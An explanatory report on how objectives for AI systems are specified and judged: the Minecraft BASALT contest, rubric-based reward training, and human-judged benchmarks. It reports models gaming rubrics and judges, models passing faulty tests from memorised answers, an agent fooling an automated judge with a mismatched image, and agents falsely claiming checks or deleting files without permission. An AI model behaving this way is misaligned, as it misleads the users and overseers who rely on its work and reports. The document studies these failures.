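The most recent results on the four tasks come from *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026), which introduces an agent called Mirror. Mirror learns from videos of people playing, without a record of which keys they pressed. One network generates the next second or two of video as it would look if a skilled player were playing. A second network predicts which keys would produce that video, and learns from what happens when those keys are pressed. Mirror was trained on the human recordings of each task and then practised for about five hours of game time.

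| Agent | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human players | 95% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Mirror | 82% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| GoUp (2022) | 36% | 36% | 18% | 91% |
| UniTeam (2022) | 64% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| KAIROS (2022) | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Best of four other Minecraft models | 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The other Minecraft models include two from 2025, JARVIS-VLA and OpenHA. Mirror did much better than GoUp's scripts on caves and matched them on waterfalls. No learned agent completed a pen or a house. Each agent had only 11 attempts per task, so 36% is four successes, and small differences mean little. The comparison included no general-purpose AI model, so it doesn't show how well the strongest models of 2026 would do.

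Instead of using human judges, Ryu and colleagues counted a cave as found when the agent entered it, and a waterfall as made when the agent had poured the water and had it in view at the end, whether or not it was beautiful. This different, easier test changes how the agents compare. GoUp's houses passed 91% of the time, almost as often as people's, but the 2022 raters had given GoUp only 1.11 for houses, compared with about 2.3 for the experts.

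Two other recent Minecraft benchmarks also score agents by rule. In one *EviCraft* (2026) task, a program checks the game's internal records once a second and awards points for 22 milestones, such as getting a certain item. This suits goals that are easy to check, which BASALT's organisers deliberately avoided. *MineExplorer* (2026) also uses people, but to check how well its rules agree with human judgement. They watch videos of an agent that runs on Claude Opus 4.6 and judge whether it completed each step.

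### Did hand-written rules win the argument?

Agents that relied heavily on hand-written rules won both BASALT contests, although Shah and colleagues had expected teams to need to use and improve methods for learning from human feedback. The organisers had dropped a couple of candidate tasks because hand-written rules might solve them, and they thought rules would fail on the remaining four unless somebody spent a very long time on them.

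A sceptic could conclude that the tasks were easier to specify than the organisers thought. The teams knew all four tasks in advance, and one decent house design was enough to beat every other agent. Ryu and colleagues' results support this, since GoUp's four-year-old scripts were still far ahead at building houses. If a company needs a machine for one fixed job, writing rules may be quicker than collecting feedback.

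In the organisers' defence, the scripts were only part of the winning agents. Both winners also learned from human recordings and tens of thousands of human labels, which count as feedback in Shah and colleagues' broad sense. The labelling may also be the kind of effort the organisers had in mind when they made their exception. In 2021, KAIROS beat obsidian by only 0.06, and its lead came entirely from the waterfall task, since its average on the other three tasks was about −0.05. GoUp won more clearly, but its score was still much closer to the baseline's than to the experts'.

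Neither winner solved the problem of writing a good reward function. A script specifies what to do, while a reward function has to score any result. Somebody can write instructions for building one acceptable house without being able to define a good house. The contests therefore don't undermine the claim that these objectives are hard to write as rewards, but they do count against the further claim that AI systems must then learn the behaviour from feedback, at least when the task is narrow and known in advance.

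The organisers also faced a specification problem. They hoped for research on human feedback but ranked teams by their agents' performance, and a team could do well without much of that research. They had partly foreseen this, and in 2022 their advisers gave separate prizes for interesting ideas. KAIROS and KABasalt each won one despite low scores.

### What the contest leaves out of deployment

BASALT imitates the lack of a written objective better than it imitates the rest of deployment. Mistakes have no real consequences, since an agent that knocks down half a village only loses a comparison, and the next attempt starts in a fresh world. The organisers created the test worlds in the same way as the training worlds, and in 2022 they made sure that suitable animals lived near the villages. A household robot has no guarantee that the kitchen it works in will resemble its training environment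 or contain what it needs.

The task description also stayed fixed throughout the contest, so nobody could look at a half-built house and ask for a bigger window. Shah and colleagues saw it as an advantage of human feedback that it can evolve as people come to understand a task better. The raters watched a few minutes of video and weren't affected by the result afterwards.

*IDAT* (2024) came closer to real use by letting people play alongside the agents. Each person did the same building task with two anonymous agents on a Minecraft server and then said which was better. The agents worked to some extent but were less interactive and reliable than people expected. Interactivity is hard to judge from a video of an agent working alone. But these people, too, played only one game with each agent. In the long run, BASALT's organisers hoped to put agents on public servers, where they would help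 players with large projects and respect local customs.

The contest also did not test whether the raters' judgements matched anything of real value. For example, a rater might approve of a house that looks right in a daytime video but has no lights, and in Minecraft monsters can appear in the dark. Shah and colleagues say that developers would need to check for this mismatch in real applications, but that it did not matter for the competition, where teams should aim for whatever the raters would prefer.

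## Can rubrics and model judges now write the objective?

BASALT's organisers paid people to judge waterfalls and houses because they thought no program could do it. A developer today could describe a beautiful waterfall in a few sentences and ask an AI model to check each video against that description. Developers now use rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for grading an output, to train language models on tasks for which nobody can write a reward function.

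### Tasks with and without an answer key

In mathematics and programming, a short program can often calculate the reward by comparing the model's final answer with a known one or running the model's code against a set of tests. This is called a verifiable reward. It takes little compute and does not depend on anyone's opinion, although models can still game software tests.

Much of what people ask of language models has no such check. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 56.4% of real use involves open-ended writing, such as fiction, advice and explanations. This is the same problem as table-clearing, since people can tell a good explanation from a poor one but cannot write a formula that does. Observing the result is easier, though, because the judge can read the whole output and doesn't have to rely on a camera.

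Rewarding only the part of a task that a program can check may make the rest worse. In *Beyond Score Prediction*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to mark school essays and give students feedback. A program can compare the model's mark with a human marker's, but it can't check the feedback this way. When the reward covered only the mark, the feedback got worse. Adding a reward based on 166 yes-or-no criteria for good feedback prevented this.

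### From criteria to a reward

Rubric-based training usually works like this:

1. A person or a model writes criteria for one prompt and gives each a weight.
2. The model in training writes several answers to the prompt.
3. Another model, the judge, marks each criterion as met or not met.
4. A program combines the marks into a reward for each answer.
5. Training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

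The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that a verifiable reward is the special case with a single criterion, "the answer is correct".

Partial marks help because step 5 compares answers to the same prompt, and the model learns nothing from the comparison if all the answers get the same reward. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how often this happens with a pass-or-fail reward. If each of eight answers has a 10% chance of passing, all eight get the same result in 0.1⁸ + 0.9⁸ ≈ 43% of cases.

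A missing criterion can reverse the ranking of two answers. Suppose a parent asks what to do about a two-month-old baby with a temperature of 38.5 °C. A doctor should see a baby that young the same day, but the rubric omits this. The weights below are those Gunjal and colleagues gave to essential (1.0), important (0.7) and optional (0.3) criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
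| Recommends frequent feeds | 1.0 | Met | Met |
| Lists warning signs | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
| Explains how to take a temperature | 0.7 | Met | Not met |
| Has a reassuring tone | 0.3 | Met | Met |
| **Reward** | | **1.00** | **0.43** |

Answer A tells the parent to wait at home unless a warning sign appears, while answer B tells them to see a doctor today and keep feeding the baby in the meantime. Training on this rubric teaches the model to write answers like A.

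Answer A still scores higher if "says that a doctor should see the baby today" is added as an essential criterion. It gets 3.0/4.0 = 0.75, and answer B gets 2.3/4.0 ≈ 0.58. For B to win, the new criterion needs a weight above 1.7, because A earns 1.7 more than B on the others. Someone therefore has to decide how many less important merits can make up for a dangerous omission, much as the designer of the table-clearing robot had to decide how much to penalize a scuffed wall.

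*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the simpler example of an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The answer gets full marks if the rubric checks only the capital. In the paper's method, one model looks for bad answers that meet every criterion, and another revises the rubric to catch them. On nine sets of paired answers, the revised rubrics identified the better answer with 77% accuracy, compared with 70% for rubrics that a model wrote in a single pass.

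### The first results

Gunjal and colleagues had language models write rubrics for about 20,000 medical prompts and 20,000 science prompts, working from reference answers. They then trained a fairly small model, with 7 billion parameters, using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the judge. For comparison, they trained the same model on marks out of ten that the judge gave without any criteria. The rubric-trained model scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, whose criteria physicians wrote, and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

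GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers in this comparison, so some of the gain may come from habits that this judge happens to reward. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but more convincing, because those questions have an answer key.

In a second experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on some of HealthBench's own prompts and tested the models on 1,000 others:

| Training method | HealthBench score |
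|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's mark out of ten | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark out of ten, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics that a model wrote with a reference answer were about as useful for training as the physicians' own. But when the model had no reference answer, its rubrics did no better than showing the judge a reference answer and asking for a score. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from telling the judge what a good answer contains, and a rubric is one way to do that.

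In these rubric runs, the judge read all the criteria and gave one overall mark, which worked better than the weighted formula. The designer doesn't have to choose numerical weights this way, but can't see how the judge balances the criteria. In another test, removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, so weights may matter less on average than the fever example suggests.

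### Rubrics that experts wrote

Writing a rubric for every prompt takes a lot of expert time, so developers would like models to do it. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, tested whether generated rubrics can replace the physicians' criteria for 105 HealthBench questions. They took answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra and had the model edit each one, as lightly as possible, to meet every criterion in a generated rubric. Then they counted how many more of the physicians' criteria the answer met:

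gain = (expert criteria met after − expert criteria met before) / expert criteria missed before

The gain was 11% for rubrics by Claude Opus 5, the strongest of the three rubric writers, and not clearly above zero for the other two. Editing answers to fail every generated criterion instead made them lose 55–70% of the physicians' criteria they had met. So a generated rubric can be used to detect that an answer has become much worse, but is a poor guide to improving one that is already good.

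The generated criteria may still have been sensible. Editing answers to meet the physicians' criteria hardly raised their scores on the generated rubrics either, so the two sets of criteria may have measured different things. The physicians' rubrics were also flawed, scoring physicians' own answers above deliberately poor ones only about 60% of the time. Finally, Skalnes and colleagues edited finished answers rather than training a model, and a model might learn other ways to meet the criteria during training.

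Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on expert rubrics in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*. Their experts wrote 1,000 prompts, mostly for business writing and planning, with 10 to 40 criteria each. Training raised the share of criteria the model met on new prompts by 15.5 percentage points, and its scores on two outside benchmarks by 8.4 and 10.1 points. Those benchmarks also grade by rubric, so the results show that the model got better at meeting many stated requirements, but they are weaker evidence of improvement in qualities that nobody listed. The researchers work for Surge AI, which sells expert-written data, so they have an interest in the result.

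Even experts had to test and refine their criteria before they could trust the judge to apply them. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge flagged the phrase "his heart". The experts had to define alliteration more precisely, then check that the judge's verdict changed when they edited the poem to break the rule.

Training a model to write rubrics can also make the rubrics vaguer. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) reports that a rubric-writing model trained further by reinforcement learning dropped many explicit requirements from the experts' lists, such as writing entirely in Spanish, and added generic qualities such as accuracy.

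### Exploiting the judge

A judge can also give credit that an answer doesn't deserve. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the judge's score as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

A model judge's score reflects both the quality of an answer and the judge's biases, such as a bias toward long or flattering answers. Training raises the overall score, so the score can improve because answers become longer or more flattering, while their true quality stays the same or falls.

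*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) measured this by grading the same answers with two judges throughout training. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stricter judge that cost 20 times as much, provided a check. On difficult HealthBench questions, both scores rose at first, but the stricter judge's score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then declined, while the training judge's kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stricter judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. Late in training, the science answers were full of repeated headers and placeholder lists.

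Leaving out a random part of the rubric at each step made these tricks less reliable. With about half the criteria missing, the average score from the stricter judge late in training was 2 points higher on the medical questions and 7 points higher on the science ones. But the science score still fell 16 points from its peak.

GPT-4o-mini was a weak judge by 2026 standards. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much a better one helps. They trained models with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as judge, and checked the results with three leading models from different companies. At regular intervals, they took the criteria the training judge had just started to credit and calculated the share, by weight, for which all three checking models denied credit.

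With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science prompts. With the stronger judge, it stayed at 15–21% on medical prompts and 19–28% on science prompts. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They accepted answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, gave credit for claims the answer never made, or accepted statements that were on the right topic but didn't make the required point.

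### Exploiting the rubric

A perfect judge would not fix a rubric that leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore compared the original medical model with the one trained using the stronger judge. The three checking models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it.

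On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this happened because the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things. About 90% of the weight was on including facts, disclaimers or formatting, and under 9% was on being correct or leaving something out. It is easy to list what an answer should include but much harder to list every way it could mislead or ramble, which is the same problem as the vase in the table-clearing example.

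The only evidence for that explanation is a correlation. No person compared the two sets of answers, although the checking models had agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with each other.

Motwani and colleagues did use human judges for short stories. With a fixed rubric, the reward rose steadily but the stories did not consistently improve. They then had a frozen copy of the original model compare stories on one criterion at a time. Every 100 steps, they added a new criterion and gave it half the total weight. People preferred the resulting stories to the original model's in 70.5% of comparisons. The method assumes that a model can recognise a better story than it can write. Human feedback rests mainly on the same assumption about people.

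### Reward code and models that watch

A language model can write the reward function for robots and simulated characters. In 2023, Eureka had a model write several reward programs, trained an agent on each, and showed the model the results so that it could write better ones. Eureka identified the best program using a measure of success that people had supplied. The model therefore wrote rewards to guide the agent's learning, but people still defined the task.

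Models have since become better at this, but their code can still omit what the designer forgot to mention, as happened with the humanoid that kicked its package. One advantage of code is that a designer can read it before training and work out what scores it would give, as Knox and colleagues did with the parked car.

A vision model can score a video of the behaviour directly, without code. This method has improved quickly, but it shares weaknesses with text judges. GPT-5.3's mistake with the folded shirt was much like giving credit for anything on the right topic, and the remedy Memmel and colleagues found is close to using a rubric.

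### Can words carry the objective?

Some researchers think most objectives can now be specified because models understand plain language. Chen and colleagues expect rubrics to become the "enduring bridge between human intentions and machine behavior". On this view, "keep the robot upright" was a hard objective in 2017 only because no program understood the phrase, so Christiano and colleagues had to give it to human raters, whereas a developer can now give it to a model.

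There is good evidence that rubrics and model judges work for many tasks. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, model-written rubrics worked as well for training as physicians' rubrics, as long as the model had a reference answer when writing them. In *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026), only 4 of 130 generated medical rubrics failed a human check. Bansal and colleagues needed experts to grade only about 100 examples, and used those grades to produce four weighted criteria for a model to apply throughout training. Stiennon and colleagues had earlier needed thousands of hours of paid human judgements for their summaries.

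The opposing view is that the criteria, the weights and the judge are all proxies that depend on human judgement. The clearest evidence comes from Mahmoud and colleagues' study, where optimising for the rubrics made answers worse even with a strong judge. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that current systems fail to judge expert human writing properly, and warns that training against such a grader would encourage more "AI slop". It proposes learning rubrics that score expert writing above the model's, so that the standard comes from expert writers.

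*QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng et al., 2026) describes a choice that every rubric writer faces. The writer can put the answer in the criterion, for example "explains that water expands when freezing due to hydrogen bonding". Almost any judge can apply that, but the writer has to know the science. If the criterion instead asks for "a scientifically accurate explanation", the judge has to know the science. So even when an objective is put into words, some person or model still has to know what a good answer is.

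Their results also show that some requests are too broad for useful criteria. Training with rubrics on the original prompts slightly lowered a model's score on a test of difficult prompts, from 71.0 to 68.6. When they rewrote the prompts as specific scenarios before training, the score rose to 76.5. The improvement is real, but it came from replacing open-ended tasks with ones that were easier to specify.

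The models that noticed the decline in quality in Mahmoud and colleagues' study had no rubric, so they could already detect some of what the rubric had left out. This supports the hopeful view, because it suggests that a broad question about quality might be a better objective than a long checklist. But the study didn't train a model on the broad question. Gunjal and colleagues trained on something similar, a single mark out of ten, and it worked worse than a rubric, although their judge was much weaker. Whether strong judges would hold up better under the same training pressure is probably the most important open question here.

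Even strong judges won't help much with outcomes that nobody records, such as whether a child recovered. A judge also has to choose between the two regulators' definitions to apply the criterion "the decision is fair". Unless the developer states that choice in the rubric, it will depend on the judge's training.

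## How well do benchmarks judged by people predict performance in real use?

A benchmark's raters are seldom the people who will rely on the model's work, so someone choosing an AI model for a real job can't treat the raters' preferences as the whole objective, the way BASALT's teams could.

Current benchmarks use human judgement in several ways. Arena, a website formerly called LMArena and Chatbot Arena, ranks models by public vote. HealthBench grades medical answers against physicians' criteria. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares models' work with that of professionals in 44 occupations. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on freelance projects that human professionals had already done for pay. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) worked with maintainers, the people who decide which changes an open-source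 project accepts.

| Benchmark | Who judges | What they see | What is scored | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Anyone who visits the site | Two anonymous answers to their own prompt | Which answer they prefer | What happens if they act on the answer |
| HealthBench | Physicians write criteria and a model applies them | A written conversation about health | The criteria that the answer meets | The patient's recovery |
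| GDPval | Experts from the industry | A finished piece of work | How it compares with a professional's | Finding out what the job requires |
| Remote Labor Index | Human evaluators | The agent's files and a professional's | The share of projects done at least as well | The client's reaction and requests for changes |
| FrontierCode | Maintainers write criteria; tests and a model apply them | A change to a project's code | Whether the project could accept it, and its quality | Discussion with a reviewer, and later upkeep |

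### Votes on two answers

A visitor to Arena types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and picks the better one or declares a tie. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, on a scale where:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead / 400))

In September 2026, Arena listed Claude Fable 5 at 1506, Claude Opus 4.6 at 1505, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 at 1500 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 1493. Fable 5's 13-point lead over Gemini 3.8 Flash means that voters would prefer Fable 5 only about 52% of the time. GLM-5.3-Flash, at 1475, would still win about 46% of its comparisons with Fable 5, although Arena listed it at less than a hundredth of the price.

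Voters ask their own questions, so their prompts are closer to real use than exam questions are. But the small leads suggest that many of those questions don't need the strongest model, or that voters can't tell which answer is better.

Votes also depend on things other than quality. Stiennon and colleagues' feedback-trained models succeeded partly because they wrote longer summaries. In May 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* described two biases in votes cast during ordinary chats. Voters favoured the model on the left, and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena now estimates each bias and removes it from the scores.

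This works for biases that Arena has thought to measure. It is harder to correct for voters who don't know the right answer to their own question. In 2026 Arena introduced an adjustment for factual accuracy, which would be unnecessary if voters reliably noticed mistakes.

### Twenty-seven private versions

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) accused Arena of favouring large companies. They examined data on 243 models and about two million comparisons. Meta had privately tested 27 versions on Arena before releasing Llama 4, and Arena's rules allowed a company to publish only the version it liked best. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models in the ranking.

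To show how this could distort scores, the researchers entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise.

Arena is right about that, but noise alone can cause the problem. Each copy's score had a margin of error of about 21 points, or a standard error of about 11. If a company tested 27 identical copies and published the best score, that score would be too high by a little over 20 points on average.

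Arena replied that the bias shrinks as a published model collects new votes. It estimated an advantage of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero after that. That is small, but the four leading models on the September list were within 13 points of each other. For companies that had tested more than ten versions at once, Arena also promised to mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

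A company can also gain by choosing between versions that really differ. Arena thinks this helps companies find their best model and, according to The Decoder, called it "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences. That is true only if the preferences people show in a quick vote match what they want from the model later. These can differ, as users who tried OpenAI's GPT-4o update before its release liked it even though it was sycophantic.

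Meta's Llama 4 entry gave Arena a reason to tighten its rules. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a version customised for human preference. Arena then also added the publicly available version to the ranking.

Singh and colleagues also tested whether a developer could train for the ranking. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a model as its judge. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard's results correlate 98.6% with Arena's, but, as in the courier example, a high correlation may not hold after training. The experiment is therefore good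 evidence that a model can improve on Arena-style prompts without improving much elsewhere, but weaker evidence of how many votes the model would gain on Arena.

### Measuring what users do

Arena has since begun to measure behaviour as well as votes. Its Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, follows people who use AI agents for jobs such as software engineering and financial analysis. Arena says its measurements include how often tasks succeed, what users say about the work, and how agents recover from errors.

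These measurements come from real use, but they are still proxies, and two of them could reward an agent for making mistakes. One was meant to measure how well an agent responds to correction. It counted only whether the agent fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out, so an agent that made more mistakes had more chances to score. The other measured how quickly an agent recovered from a failed command, so an agent whose commands never failed got no credit. Amodei and colleagues described the same problem using the example of an office robot that makes messes so that it can clean them up.

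Arena changed both measures in the autumn of 2026. The first now covers every turn that Arena can judge, and the second counts failures per command. The old versions could mislead a buyer even if no agent had exploited them, because they understated how good the most careful agents were.

Users also miss some failures. For example, they have no reason to complain if they believe a model's false claim that it checked something. In October 2026, Arena compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions and found that even leading models sometimes made such claims or deleted files without permission.

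### Criteria for an answer nobody has seen yet

HealthBench uses experts instead of ordinary voters. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it. It has 5,000 conversations about health, each with criteria for a good reply.

HealthBench grades answers against criteria from physicians, who recognise dangerous omissions that most patients would miss. Leading models' worst-case scores on it were about a third below their averages, so a model averaging 60% would score about 40% in the worst case. A parent who asks once about a child's fever gets a single answer, so the average may be a poor guide to whether that answer is safe. The models were also unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information. Skalnes and colleagues found that the physicians' criteria don't always favour the better answer.

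Software seems easier to grade because a program can run the code. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real projects, and tests decide whether a model has solved each one. Three experts had checked every problem, yet the tests had serious faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit in which at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts.

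They found serious faults in 82 of the 138:

- In 49 problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One set of tests needed a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentioned, so correct solutions with another name failed.
- In 26 problems, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description covered a single bug, but the tests covered three.
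- The other seven had various faults.

OpenAI chose problems that o3 found difficult, so the share of faulty ones in the whole benchmark is probably much lower than 59%. But the 82 faulty problems it found make up 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved all the others would score about 84%, and the best score when OpenAI published its audit was 80.9%. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* had estimated an error rate of 5–10% and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

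Some models could pass the faulty tests because they had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the problem description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning referred to the software version that had introduced the setting. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a problem's description and official fix when given only the problem's ID number. The benchmark therefore underrated models that wrote correct code in an unexpected way and overrated models that remembered the answers.

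### Would a maintainer accept it?

Lu and colleagues built FrontierCode to measure whether a project would accept an AI system's code. More than 20 maintainers wrote the 150 tasks in its first version, which came out in June 2026. They divided their criteria into blockers, which would make them reject a change, and less important ones such as readability. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

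One task asked for a new function to print all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for only the first line of each long warning and printed the other lines directly. Both methods produce the same output, so an ordinary test would pass. But if somebody later changes the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line of each long warning will go there. The maintainer had classed this as a problem that must be fixed before the code could be merged.

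Tests and a language model, rather than the maintainers themselves, check each model's code against the maintainers' criteria, so the maintainers have to foresee what might be wrong with it. To find gaps in the criteria, each task's author writes a bad solution designed to pass and a valid but unusual one that ought to pass. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode accepts bad solutions 81% less often than SWE-bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench Verified.

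Cognition, the company behind FrontierCode, has its own coding agent. It keeps the benchmark's tasks secret so that models can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from auditing the tests as OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, which covers an updated version, labels the benchmark "Not enough info".

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scores 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, the current version, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 45.5% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. In real projects, a reviewer can ask for changes before accepting the code, so a model that scores zero might need only one comment to get its work accepted.

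### Work that somebody paid for

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both compare AI systems' work with a professional's, but in October 2025 they gave very different impressions. GDPval concluded that the best models' work was approaching experts' work in quality, while the best agent on the Remote Labor Index matched or beat the professional on only 2.5% of projects.

The choice of tasks probably explains much of the difference. GDPval covers typical work from the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy, supplied by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. The Remote Labor Index includes a lot of architecture, animation, audio and 3D design work, which requires an agent to operate specialised software. Saying that an AI system is as good as a professional therefore means little unless we know which job it was tested on.

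Patwardhan and colleagues also found that models did better when the task came with more context. In deployment, somebody has to provide that context, and they may not know what the model needs.

More recent GDPval figures come mainly from a variant called GDPval-AA. Labellerr's *Claude Fable 5 vs Mythos 5* reports scores of 1932 for Fable 5 and 1890 for Opus 4.8. These scores rank models against each other, so they don't show how close either model is to a human expert.

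The Remote Labor Index has 240 projects, worth $144,000 in total according to The Decoder. In one, a client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. In another, a tree-care company needs a one-minute animated advertisement. Human evaluators compare the agent's files with the professional's and decide whether a paying client would accept the agent's work.

Scores have risen quickly. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by mid-2026. In November, Anthropic gave Fable 5.2 a score of 41.3%, or about 99 projects, compared with six for the best agent a year earlier. Part of the rise up to Fable 5 came from a better setup for the agents. For example, a second agent now reviews the work as a demanding client would, and the first revises it until the reviewer is satisfied or the money runs out. Real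 users can arrange this too, so it is fair to count the improvement it brings.

A score of 41.3% doesn't mean that a company can hand over 41.3% of its projects, because it won't know in advance which ones will turn out well. Suppose a professional charges $600 for a project, the average in this benchmark. An agent's attempt costs $150, checking it costs $50, and the company hires the professional whenever the attempt fails. The average cost per project is then:

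$150 + $50 + 0.587 × $600 ≈ $552

The company saves $48 per project. With a success rate of 15.8%, the same arrangement would cost about $705, so it would be cheaper to hire the professional from the start. If checking took a few hours of an expert's time, even a 41.3% success rate might not be high enough to save money.

### Paying for closer judgement

In the Remote Labor Index, a person examines what each agent produced. This makes the benchmark closer to deployment than FrontierCode in one important way, but also much more expensive to repeat.

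Most of the human work in FrontierCode happens before any model is tested. The maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each of 150 tasks, or over 6,000 hours in total. Grading is then automatic, so Lu and colleagues could run each model five times at every level of reasoning effort. With three levels, that makes 2,250 solutions per model that no person has to read.

For the Remote Labor Index, people have to judge 240 new pieces of work for every model. If each took an hour, one round would take 240 hours and fifteen would take 3,600. Running the agents is also expensive. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, or as much as $36,000 for one round and $540,000 for fifteen. With one round, chance alone leaves a score of 41.3% uncertain by about six percentage points either way. Evaluators might also disagree about what a client would accept.

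Center for AI Safety tried to reduce the cost with an automated judge, an AI agent that opened the files and inspected them. They adjusted it to match people's verdicts on four older systems and then tried it on two newer models:

| Model | Human judges | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

In one of GPT-5.5's projects, for example, a client wanted a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model and made an attractive picture separately with an image generator. Anyone who opened the 3D file could see that the two didn't match, but a judge that can't operate the software reliably would see only the picture. OpenAI's robot hand had fooled its human judges in much the same way.

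FrontierCode uses human work much as a written reward function does, while the Remote Labor Index uses it much as human feedback does. FrontierCode's maintainers have to anticipate each fault, but a program can then check for it any number of times. The evaluators on the Remote Labor Index can notice faults that nobody anticipated, but someone has to pay them to examine every new result.

Arena is a partial exception, since its visitors bring real questions and judge the answers for free. It is cheap because each judgement takes little effort, but that also limits what the votes can show, since few visitors would spend an hour checking a 3D model before voting.

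### Do the scores carry over?

The best test of a benchmark would be to score several models, give them to similar groups of workers for a few months, and compare the results. Such direct evidence is scarce, and the closest is about code. Lu and colleagues cite experiments by the evaluation group METR, which found that models with high scores on older coding benchmarks often wrote changes that human maintainers would not accept. Passing tests therefore overstates how useful a model's code is, but the experiments don't establish whether the model with the higher score is still the better choice.

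Comparing benchmarks gives some indirect evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 were one point apart on Arena's September list, but Opus 4.6 scored 4.17% on the Remote Labor Index and Fable 5 scored 15.8%. Fable 5 was also tested under better conditions, so the difference between the models explains only part of that gap. Still, anyone relying on the votes would have expected the two to be about equally useful.

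Anthropic's figures allow a comparison of newer models, including on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work with both a rubric score and an Elo rating, the kind chess players get from their wins and losses.

| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | Remote Labor Index | AA-Briefcase, rubric | AA-Briefcase, Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% | 41.3% | 66.1% | 1785 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 21.3% | 61.2% | 1800 |
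| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 20.8% | 52.0% | 1569 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 41.1% | – | 61.8% | 1611 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 32.4% | 17.9% | 61.5% | 1669 |

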